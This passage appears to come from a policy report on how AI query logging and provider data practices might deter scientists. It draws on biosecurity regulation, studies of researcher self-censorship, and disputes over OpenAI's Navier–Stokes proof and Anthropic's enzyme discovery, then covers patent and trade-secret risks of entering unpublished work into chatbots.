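Dias and colleagues reported a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, which was not subject to new security rules. Dividing the select-agent increases by the *Klebsiella* increase gives a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

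The number of papers rose even though each dollar produced fewer of them, because the government was spending so much more on biodefence. Suppose anthrax funding had grown from $2 million to $20 million a year. At the rates in the table, papers would have risen from 34 to 60 a year while papers per dollar fell by more than four-fifths, so anyone counting only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm.

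The rules can't explain the whole loss of efficiency either. *Pathogen Security* objects that the study didn't account for the kind of research involved. A vaccine trial in monkeys costs far more per paper than sequencing a genome, and after 2001 the government presumably wanted more vaccines. Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden rise in funding makes a field look inefficient for a while.

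A smaller result is the most suggestive of a chilling effect. Papers written jointly by US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax, and the anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, where the select-agent rules should have mattered least. Scientists may have been more cautious than the law required, although foreign partners could have had other reasons to choose different collaborators.

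### Paperwork, delay, stigma and surveillance

The scientists Casman interviewed complained mostly about administration. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money was being spent on guards, walls and security cameras, as Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They had to record exact volumes even when moving droplets of virus between containers in the same laboratory.

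Berger and colleagues later interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies about the rules. They counted researchers' frustration as a separate burden, alongside time and money. The burdens in their examples and Grant's can be compared with those a query log would impose.

| Burden | Under rules on dangerous research | Under query logging |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and money | Background checks and suitability assessments could cost over $2,000 per person for the most dangerous agents | Almost none for the user |
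| Delay | Clearance at one US Army laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010 | None, unless a flag suspends the account or the provider vets users first |
| Stigma | Scientists felt that some of the public and some biosecurity specialists disapproved of dual-use research | Possible, if certain subjects regularly attract flags |
| Surveillance | From 2012, institutions had to monitor people with access to the most dangerous agents and set up a system for reporting colleagues | The main burden |

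Money and delay had the clearest effects. Many laboratories gave up their registration after the rules tightened in 2005, and others did so after 2012. Several institutions cut back programmes for visiting scientists. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners, whose checks took longest, because they could not afford to pay people waiting for clearance. Institutions, rather than individual scientists, made many of these decisions. A university might likewise ban a logged AI tool whether or not its virologists minded being logged.

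There is less evidence on the effects of surveillance alone. Officials at several universities told Berger and colleagues that their researchers resented the intrusive suitability programme, which at some institutions included a yearly psychiatrist's review. The officials had not seen anyone leave to avoid it, but they thought it added to a general resentment of the "big brother" character of the rules, which played a part in some departures.

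These officials helped run the system, and they could not have met the students who chose another field because of it. Berger and colleagues did not try to count the effects. Still, if annual psychiatric reviews drove out few established researchers, a query log is unlikely to drive out many. A log could more easily affect small decisions, such as whether to ask one more question, but none of these studies tried to detect effects of that kind.

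### Rewording proposals and dropping topics

Counting papers can't reveal which projects scientists disguised or never began. The sociologist Joanna Kempner asked them.

*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005) drew on interviews with 41 researchers in fields from neuroscience to sociology. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem-cell research, and more than half by unwritten rules. Some avoided experiments on dogs because they feared animal-rights activists. One of them wanted to "lunatic-proof" their life as far as possible.

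In a fuller account, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) report that the constraint scientists mentioned most often was the expectation of getting into trouble. The scientists learned where the limits were from stories about colleagues whose careers had suffered, some of them known only within one department. This fits Penney's finding that people become more careful after someone they know receives a legal threat.

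Kempner approached 95 researchers, mostly at top-ranked universities. Of the 41 who took part, only nine were microbiologists. Merz said the study was not designed to measure how common such constraints were. It also left out anyone the constraints had already driven out of academia.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied researchers who knew that outsiders had singled out their work. In July 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

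Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then surveyed all 162 of those involved, of whom 82 replied. Their answers included the following:

- 51% had removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of later proposals.
- 17% had dropped a study or chosen not to renew one.
- 7% had reframed their research to make it less politically sensitive.
- Four people had changed jobs or left the country, and one of them had given up academic research.

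According to the paper's abstract, a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure combines those who dropped studies with those who only reframed them. Ten percent were proud to be on the list, but they also censored themselves.

These figures could be too high or too low, because the people who took part may not have been typical of the whole group. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk. If none of the 80 who did not reply had changed anything, 26% of the whole group would have removed words and about 9% would have dropped a study. If all 80 had done both, the shares would be 75% and 58%. Kempner also warns that people may have misremembered their reasons, and that the study can't prove the controversy caused the changes.

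This was a political attack on research into sex and drug use, not a security measure. But it resembles logging in that most of the researchers assumed the lobbyists had found them through a keyword search of the NIH's public grant database, so they changed the words that a search would catch. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. NIH staff often recommended such changes.

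Most of the grant holders saw the rewording as cosmetic and continued with the same research. Because the rewording had removed the keywords, Kempner could not use keyword searches to find out whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen. Biologists who thought that a classifier looked for certain words could reword their prompts in the same way.

### Fear of investigation

The US Department of Justice started its China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage, and investigated some academics over their links with China. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. According to SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, 45% said they were avoiding applying for federal grants and 61% had considered leaving the country. The state-owned China Daily (2023) also reported that 42% of respondents were afraid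 to conduct research and 65% worried about working with Chinese colleagues.

Frightened scientists had more reason to answer such a survey. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) discloses that the forum, an advocacy group, commissioned the survey and that two of the report's authors chair the forum's data committee. Publication records give some independent support. SCCEI reports that departures of China-born scientists from the US rose by 75% after 2018, and that two thirds of those who moved went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of that increase.

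The NIH ran its own investigations into undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards. It also reports interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had past, current or planned projects with China. Most were reluctant to start or continue such projects. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, so part of the fall is due to direct punishment rather than fear. According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH's director, acknowledged that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

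The survey is poor evidence of how many scientists would be deterred by logging. A prosecutors' investigation targets a named person and can end in prison, so it is far more frightening than a query log. The investigations were also about foreign ties, so scientists could not have avoided them by changing research topics.

It does suggest who they might be. In several cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, users' locations or links to foreign institutions made their work look suspicious. A Chinese-born virologist in Ohio who has watched colleagues lose grants over such links has more reason than most to imagine how a reviewer would judge her account, a difference that an average across all biologists would hide.

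### From a funding pause to a ban

US policy on dual-use research has changed repeatedly since October 2014, when the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. The government ended the pause in December 2017, after introducing a special review for experiments that might create pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined this review with older rules on dual-use research and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

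On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the 2024 policy. Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In a notice dated 18 June, the NIH (2025) gave all its grant holders until 30 June to search their projects, including unfunded collaborations, for anything that met the definition. It would consider no exceptions.

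The NIH suspended more than 40 awards under a policy about pandemics, and a letter to the White House listed another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign, counted at least 22 tuberculosis research awards among those suspended. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for such a policy because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, specialists at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called the removals inappropriate and told them to submit the full list. In misuse monitoring, this would be like human reviewers dismissing some flags as false positives and a senior official restoring them. In September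 2026, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* reported that 40 projects were still on hold, including antibody research with no direct connection to altering a pathogen.

The permanent rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies mostly relied on lists of pathogens. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, altering its host range, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding after an independent board reviews it, which should take about 90 days.

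The virologist's influenza question is about host range. To find out whether a mutation helps her strain to grow in mammalian cells, she would naturally put that mutation into a strain that lacks it. Before she applies for a grant, she must state in writing whether the experiment falls under the policy. A "substantial risk" leads to a ban, while something that "could potentially" happen leads to a review. If she says that the policy does not apply, the board may audit her answer, as it can for up to a quarter of such statements each year. If she fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, she could lose her current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

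Asking an AI tool about the mutation remains legal, because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". But a scientist must stop work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if her research may have gone beyond what the policy allows. A dated query log could show when she first suspected this, so a cautious researcher might avoid putting the suspicion into words, even if she trusted the AI provider.

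Scientists on both sides of the debate object to the policy's vague wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping the broad categories of research the policy covers would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

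Guidance from the funding agencies should settle some of the doubts, though the policy gives two deadlines for it, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies issue guidance and set up the review board. Counts of suspended awards measure only the direct effect of the rules, because they leave out proposals that scientists decided not to write.

### Experiments that should be deterred

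Supporters of oversight can point to the anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years at the US Army's infectious-disease institute. If the FBI was right, professional standing does not guarantee good intentions, and checks that don't cover people already working in the laboratory would have missed him. Some accidents and experiments also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defends the ban on these grounds.

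Many scientists accept limits in principle. Of the 41 whom Kempner interviewed for *Forbidden Knowledge*, 23 agreed that society has the right to restrict what scientists study and how, and 15 disagreed. They agreed much more about methods; 36 said that a journal should reject a paper based on unethically collected data. They objected to interference by politicians who did not understand the science.

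Oversight can also protect scientists from stricter outside regulation. Kempner and colleagues argue in the 2011 article that when researchers publicly agree to stop a line of work, as geneticists did in 1975 over recombinant DNA, they hold off such regulation and reassure the public that science deserves its money and independence. Weak oversight can have the opposite effect. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal NIH committee that in 2016, during the funding pause, let through a proposal for work on high-risk coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and the emails do not show that these experiments had anything to do with the pandemic. The emails do help explain why critics of the NIH were unwilling to leave such decisions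 to its staff in 2025.

The benefit depends on how accurately the rules pick out dangerous work. The 2026 policy bars federal money for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. It also bars money for creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use and against which existing life might have no defence. Scientists disagree about whether to ban mirror research this early, but if a researcher drops a plan for either kind of work because she expects trouble, a defender of the rules can reasonably call that a success. It is much harder to say the same of a tuberculosis project that the NIH's own specialists may have tried to take off the list.

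## Disputes over unpublished research entered into AI tools

AI providers have started to compete with the scientists who use their tools, unlike officials who enforce biosecurity rules, who do not compete with the scientists they regulate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a famous mathematical proof and Anthropic announced a new enzyme system. In each case, a researcher who had entered closely related unpublished work into the company's tools wondered whether that work had contributed. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises Tom Howarth's 20 October *Science* article on both cases. Neither researcher claimed to have proof that a company had used his work.

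### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

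Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were studying fluids pushed by a smooth outside force. It was a personal project, with no agreement between their employers. They used several AI tools, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout. Progress was slow for most of a year, but on 15 August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they verified the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

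OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, the agents proved that a smooth force can drive a fluid at rest to a singularity. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

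Buckmaster had also heard a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem, and Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed news of their progress to OpenAI. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI, and three days later he spoke to him and Sébastien Bubeck, another researcher there. By Buckmaster's account, they first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, but during the call he learned that a whole team had worked on it. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions or given it access to them. They replied that the model did not look up user data. He asked about training again and, he says, got no answer.

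The talks also led to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before then, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

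By the time of Howarth's article, OpenAI was more definite. Research POP reports that the company said its investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. "Recent" may exclude the project's earlier months, though the pair's main advances came in August. OpenAI also conducted the investigation itself, so anyone who distrusted its first statement has little more reason to trust its second.

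Outsiders can check the mathematics for signs of copying. OpenAI's Euler result involved no outside force and the pair's did, so the agents did not simply copy that result. The Navier–Stokes proof does use a smooth force, which Buckmaster called a "red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. But some of the official problem's four versions allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credits with the basic idea. A model with access to their work could have taken the same approach without seeing anyone's drafts, so the shared approach is much weaker evidence of copying than it first seems.

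### The enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, introduced a biology research group that the company had formed that spring and said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system, whose function is not yet known, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template), a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

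According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to notice the repeats and partner protein.

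Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, disagreed. Martínez Ron (2026) reported in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* that Rodríguez Mestre said he had described the system in 2022 and had shared the data with Claude. His drafts and analyses were in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, made a related point, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

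Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, according to Research POP. If true, this rules out training on Mestre's drafts. It leaves open whether anyone read them, though no evidence has emerged that anyone did.

Anthropic also published *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, in which Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session transcripts from the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They attribute this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. These signals suggest a general ability to recognise any repetitive sequence, which is evidence against Claude having recalled Mestre's drafts.

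Claude's transcripts are not enough to settle the whole question, because Anthropic's scientists chose reverse transcriptases as the test case before the agents began. One obvious reason to choose them is that biotechnology already relies on these enzymes. But if anything had drawn the scientists' attention to Mestre's subject, the evidence would be in their own messages and notes.

Mestre's side is harder to check than Buckmaster's. Mathematicians can compare two sets of released proofs, but Recul points out that no outsider can compare Anthropic's findings with research that Mestre has not published. Dated files could establish that he noticed the pattern first, but not that Anthropic got it from him.

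### Four ways an idea could reach a provider's researchers

People who say that a company "used" a scientist's chats may mean quite different things, so a denial may address one suspicion but not another.

| Route | Evidence it would leave | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the query logs | Records of who opened the account, and when | The provider, or an auditor or court with access to its systems |
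| The provider trains a model on the text | Records of the training data; perhaps the scientist's own phrases or mistakes in the model's answers | The provider for the records; anyone who can use the model for the answers |
| The provider analyses topics across many users | Database searches, internal reports and messages about them | The provider, or an auditor or court |
| Rumour or independent discovery | Messages between people, earlier publications, dated prompts and agent transcripts | Anyone for the publications; the people and companies involved for the rest |

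Staff and contractors open chats to review flags or improve the product, among other reasons, so a record that someone had opened Buckmaster's sessions would not prove that OpenAI took anything. An investigator would need to know whether that person had any contact with the team working on the proof. Finding no such record would be reassuring only if the system logged every kind of access, including direct database searches by engineers.

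It is harder to trace whether a model was trained on a draft. If the draft contained an unusual mistake, such as a wrong exponent in one formula, and the model later produced the formula with that mistake, this would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the draft. But the absence of such traces would prove little, since models also learn from text that they cannot repeat. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the draft and see whether it still found the proof, but for a leading model this would be too expensive to be realistic.

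Removing names can make the problem worse, because a provider that has separated text from the account that produced it may be unable to find a particular person's contribution. This may be why OpenAI could not at first rule out a contribution from de-identified data, though the company did not explain. "Data derived from their usage" could also mean much less than the drafts, such as a record of which answers users had accepted. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the pair's private work had trained the model, and asked whether the owner of a closed model could ever prove where the model's ideas came from.

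Based on the dates, the pair's chats could have been used in training. The pair had their Euler result 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version during the search. Still, OpenAI would have had to work quickly to turn chats from mid-August into useful training data by early September.

Howarth was also concerned that analysing many conversations together might show which problems were attracting attention, where researchers were stuck, and which lines of work seemed close to a breakthrough. A company could then set its own model to work on a promising problem without taking anyone's solution. Liao and colleagues' study of ChatGPT shows that the same kind of analysis can be harmless. It compared how often scientists in seven broad fields, such as biology and mathematics, asked for clarification, checking or revision. Figures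 for the whole of mathematics reveal nothing about one project. Small research groups need special protection in aggregate data, because the same figures for singularities in fluid equations might reveal that two people had stopped struggling with the problem.

There is no evidence that either company did this. But a statement that nobody accessed "specific user data", or that a company did not train on transcripts, doesn't clearly rule it out. OpenAI's later finding would rule it out if the investigation covered how the company chose its problems as well as how it trained the model.

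Rumour is the only route on which the two sides partly agree. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Knowing that someone has solved a problem is valuable even without the method, because it makes an expensive attempt look worthwhile. According to OpenAI, the rumour was only that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that more information reached OpenAI. The messages that spread the rumour would show who is right, and many are probably on the phones of people who work for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

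### How much a coincidence proves

A company will often announce a result that one of its users was already working on, even if nobody at the company has looked at the logs. Suppose five groups have unpublished work on a problem, and each independently has a 40% chance of having entered that work into the company's tool. If the company then solves the problem by itself, the chance that at least one group had entered its work is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

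Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the company had used its logs should therefore barely change their mind after learning of the overlap. The overlap would be certain if the company had used the logs and 92% likely if it had not, so the 1% rises only to about 1.1%. If a single group were working on the problem, the overlap would be only 40% likely by chance, and the 1% would rise to about 2.5%. So Buckmaster was right to care how many other people were using his approach, but even in a very small field, an overlap does not prove that the company used its logs. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice of notation would be much stronger evidence.

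The calculation uses only invented figures and assumes the groups are independent, but it suggests that such disputes will become common. More scientists are putting unpublished work into these tools, and the companies that make them are doing more research of their own.

Two accusations cannot be used to estimate how often providers misuse scientists' work. The published cases could overstate the problem, because innocent coincidences are bound to occur, but they could also understate it. Both disputes arose because a company announced a striking result under its own name. If an employee took a smaller idea from a log and used it to choose next year's project, the scientist would probably never find out.

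### Safety logs and training data

Buckmaster asked about training and about the model's access to his sessions, and Anthropic's reply to Mestre was about training. Neither man is reported to have blamed misuse monitoring. The difference between training and misuse monitoring matters for preventing such disputes, because a provider can store the same conversation separately for each purpose.

Providers store training data separately from the safety log, the copy kept for misuse monitoring. If a provider added a draft to its training data on the second day, the draft would remain there after the safety log was deleted on the thirtieth. Even if the provider promised not to train on the draft, staff with access to the safety log could read it there until the log was deleted.

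A provider that stopped keeping safety logs could still train on its users' text, so it would lose a means of catching misuse without preventing training. Safety logging and training can overlap, however. Howarth's article advises scientists to check whether their settings allow training and to look for exceptions for feedback and safety review. A biologist who has opted out of training might not realise that rating an answer, or having a conversation flagged, could bring the conversation under different terms.

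Monitoring also worries scientists more when the provider does research in their field. A virologist may accept that a stranger will check her queries for signs of weapons work but object if that person socializes with the company's own biologists. A provider could reduce this worry by barring its research staff from safety logs and letting an outsider inspect the access records. If Anthropic or OpenAI could have cited such an inspection in September, it would have answered suspicions about staff reading logs much better than by denying them.

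### What researchers and organisations did about their doubts

Neither case proves that a company took anything, but both show that suspicion alone can change what people do. Mestre told Martínez Ron that he would leave Claude and advised others to look for alternatives. Research POP notes that the researchers in Howarth's article have become more interested in how the tools handle data and what agents can do, rather than simply giving up AI. If Mestre moves to another company's chatbot, he will still be sending his work to someone else's server. Running an open-weight model on his own machine, which Howarth's article suggests for especially sensitive work, would protect him more.

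Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making AI-written proofs readable, but he released rough versions instead, which he blamed on outside pressure. He apologised for them and called one of the papers "AI slop". The pressure came from the rumour and OpenAI's rival proof rather than from a log. But a scientist who believes that a provider can see her progress has the same reason to rush, and rushing makes her papers worse even if the provider never looked.

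Scientists had such worries without being in any public dispute. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft watched 15 scientists use AI tools to explore literature and develop ideas, according to Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers*. Two of the 15 (13%) directly raised the confidentiality of their prompts. One believed that companies would train on prompts, which "has the potential to leak your research question or research data". With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Others may have had the same worry but not thought to mention it while they worked.

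Some precautions take little effort. Howarth's article suggests that scientists keep their own record of their AI use, outside the provider's platform, to document when they developed an idea. Such a record would help Mestre show what he knew and when, but not what happened inside Anthropic. The article also warns that material covered by a confidentiality duty or a collaboration agreement may be unsuitable for any outside service.

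In 2026, some firms restricted their use of advanced models, and customers in regulated industries objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which the company has since relaxed for some organisations.

These reactions show that retention terms can affect whether an organisation adopts a tool, and that a provider may change those terms for customers it wants to keep. They are not evidence that anyone had misused the logs. A bank or hospital may have legal duties about where its data goes that would require it to object to mandatory storage even if it trusted the provider completely. Its lawyers also have reason to be cautious, since they would be blamed for a leak but get little credit for a discovery made with AI.

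Individual scientists have much less bargaining power. Buckmaster paid for his group's AI tools, including a large bill from OpenAI, out of his own research funds, and Mestre kept his drafts in a private account. Apparently neither had a university contract that limited what the company could do with his work, or an institution that could demand to see the company's records afterwards.

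## Patents, trade secrets, peer review and court orders

A scientist's contract with an AI provider affects her legal rights even if nobody misuses her text. Suppose a university chemist has made a new catalyst but has not applied for a patent. On 1 March she pastes its structure and recipe into a chatbot on her personal account and asks for a clearer description. The provider's consumer terms let it store her text, train on it and have staff read it. A week later she repeats the request on an account her university pays for, under a contract that requires the provider to keep her text confidential and forbids training on it. The provider logs her queries in both sessions.

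### When a description becomes public

An invention must be new to be patented. Under US law it is not new if, before the filing date, someone had patented it, described it in a printed publication, used it publicly, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. A document usually counts as published if a specialist could have found it with reasonable diligence. IPWatchdog's *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights* (2026) argues that storing a prompt does not publish it, because members of the public can't search a provider's logs. US law also lets inventors file within a year of their own disclosures, so even if a court decided that the chemist had published her catalyst on 1 March, she would have a year from that date to file.

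Europe has no general grace period. According to Stites & Harbison's *Patent Risks of Using AI*, the European Patent Office (EPO) treats as prior art everything made available to the public anywhere in the world, in writing, in speech, by use or "in any other way". With narrow exceptions, this includes the applicant's own disclosures. Telling one person who is free to pass the information on can make it public. But an EPO board of appeal held in 2012 that sending an email over the internet did not by itself make it public, so a copy on another company's computers is not automatically a publication.

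For the chemist's personal account, the European question is whether the provider's staff are free to pass on what they can read. Mondaq's *Does Using ChatGPT Count as a Public Disclosure* warns that letting OpenAI's employees review an invention is likely to count as public disclosure, because they have no confidentiality agreement with the user. IPWatchdog replies that a provider has obligations under its own terms and is not "the public". That argument is more convincing for the university's contract than for consumer terms, which often give the provider wide freedom to use the text.

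Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, worry that a model trained on a prompt could reproduce the idea for other users. They suggest that courts might treat an idea as disclosed when it is submitted. They cite the US patent office's AI tool for finding relevant earlier inventions, but that tool searches documents that are already public. To get the chemist's recipe from a chatbot, a stranger would have to ask the right question of a model that had learned the recipe well enough to repeat it. IPWatchdog adds that the public cannot find an answer given privately to one person. Neither article cites a case in which someone lost a patent because of a chatbot prompt, so both arguments are predictions about what courts would do.

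Some prompts do become public. The terms of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, allowed its operator to release conversations, and the operator published about a million of them. If the catalyst recipe were in that collection, it would count against any European patent application filed after publication, and against any American one filed more than a year after.

The amount of detail matters too. UT Southwestern's *Public Disclosures*, a university guide for inventors, treats a description as non-public if it is too general for another specialist to make or use the invention. The chemist would therefore take much less risk by asking which solvents suit this type of reaction than by pasting in the recipe.

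A log can also be evidence of who invented something. Only a human can be an inventor under US law, and the patent office's guidance of November 2025 restored the ordinary test of who conceived the invention. A rival could use the log to attack the patent if it shows that the chatbot suggested the change that made the catalyst work. But if the chemist described that change in her first message, the log would help her defend the patent, and she could lose that evidence by deleting it.

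### Reasonable steps to keep a secret

Under US and EU law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The chemist intends to publish her catalyst, and a patent application would normally become public after 18 months anyway. But she might keep her purification method and her list of failed recipes secret for a company she plans to found.

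Her personal account is a bigger problem for trade secrets than for patents. The owner of a trade secret has to prove that she protected it, whereas the burden of proving a patent invalid falls on the challenger. Trade-secret law also has no grace period for disclosures. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people with no duty to keep it confidential. In January 2026, a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. The plaintiff had developed her "frameworks" with ChatGPT, and the court dismissed her trade-secret claims because she had voluntarily shared the information with OpenAI without taking reasonable measures to protect it. Her appeal was still pending when Golan and colleagues wrote about the case in May.

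Consumer settings may not protect a scientist's confidential information. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published terms and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. On at least two services, clicking thumbs up or down could allow training on that conversation even if the user had opted out. Reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them. Gemini's interface warns users not to enter confidential information, and a rival's lawyer would certainly cite that warning in a dispute.

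Careless use of an AI tool does not automatically end trade secret protection. The law requires only reasonable steps to keep information secret, so a court might excuse one careless session by a scientist who otherwise kept her notebooks locked. According to IPWatchdog, however, a single uncontrolled disclosure can defeat the owner's case.

The university account puts her in a much better position, because companies routinely share secrets with suppliers under confidentiality agreements. The provider's safety staff may still be able to read her text, but their employer has promised to protect it. She should save the terms, settings and model name, as IPWatchdog advises, because terms can differ between models on the same account. For example, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule at first applied even to customers who had negotiated zero data retention. A laboratory that had promised a business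 partner that nothing would be stored could have broken that promise by switching models.

### Manuscripts, patients and partners

An institutional account doesn't entitle a scientist to share someone else's text. If the chemist reviews a competitor's paper, she owes a duty of confidentiality to the journal and the paper's authors, and her university's contract with the AI provider does not release her from it.

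Research funders and journals restrict how peer reviewers use AI tools, to protect confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and the National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading proposals to tools it had not approved. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts where they cannot be sure of confidentiality. These rules for reviewers do not apply to an author who asks a chatbot to polish her own application, although she may need her co-authors' consent and may have to declare the AI's help.

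Inventors depend on reviewers to keep their work confidential. UT Southwestern's guidance lists papers awaiting acceptance and unfunded federal grant applications as non-public disclosures. A reviewer who pastes one into a chatbot without permission has broken her promise of confidentiality, even if the provider deletes the text an hour later. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, so this is probably the most common of the problems described here, though some of those scientists will have had permission.

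Further duties apply to data about research participants. A US hospital normally needs a special contract before it sends identifiable patient records to an outside service, and European law requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on a university's behalf. A study's consent form may set stricter limits than either. A rare mutation and a home town may together identify a patient who isn't named.

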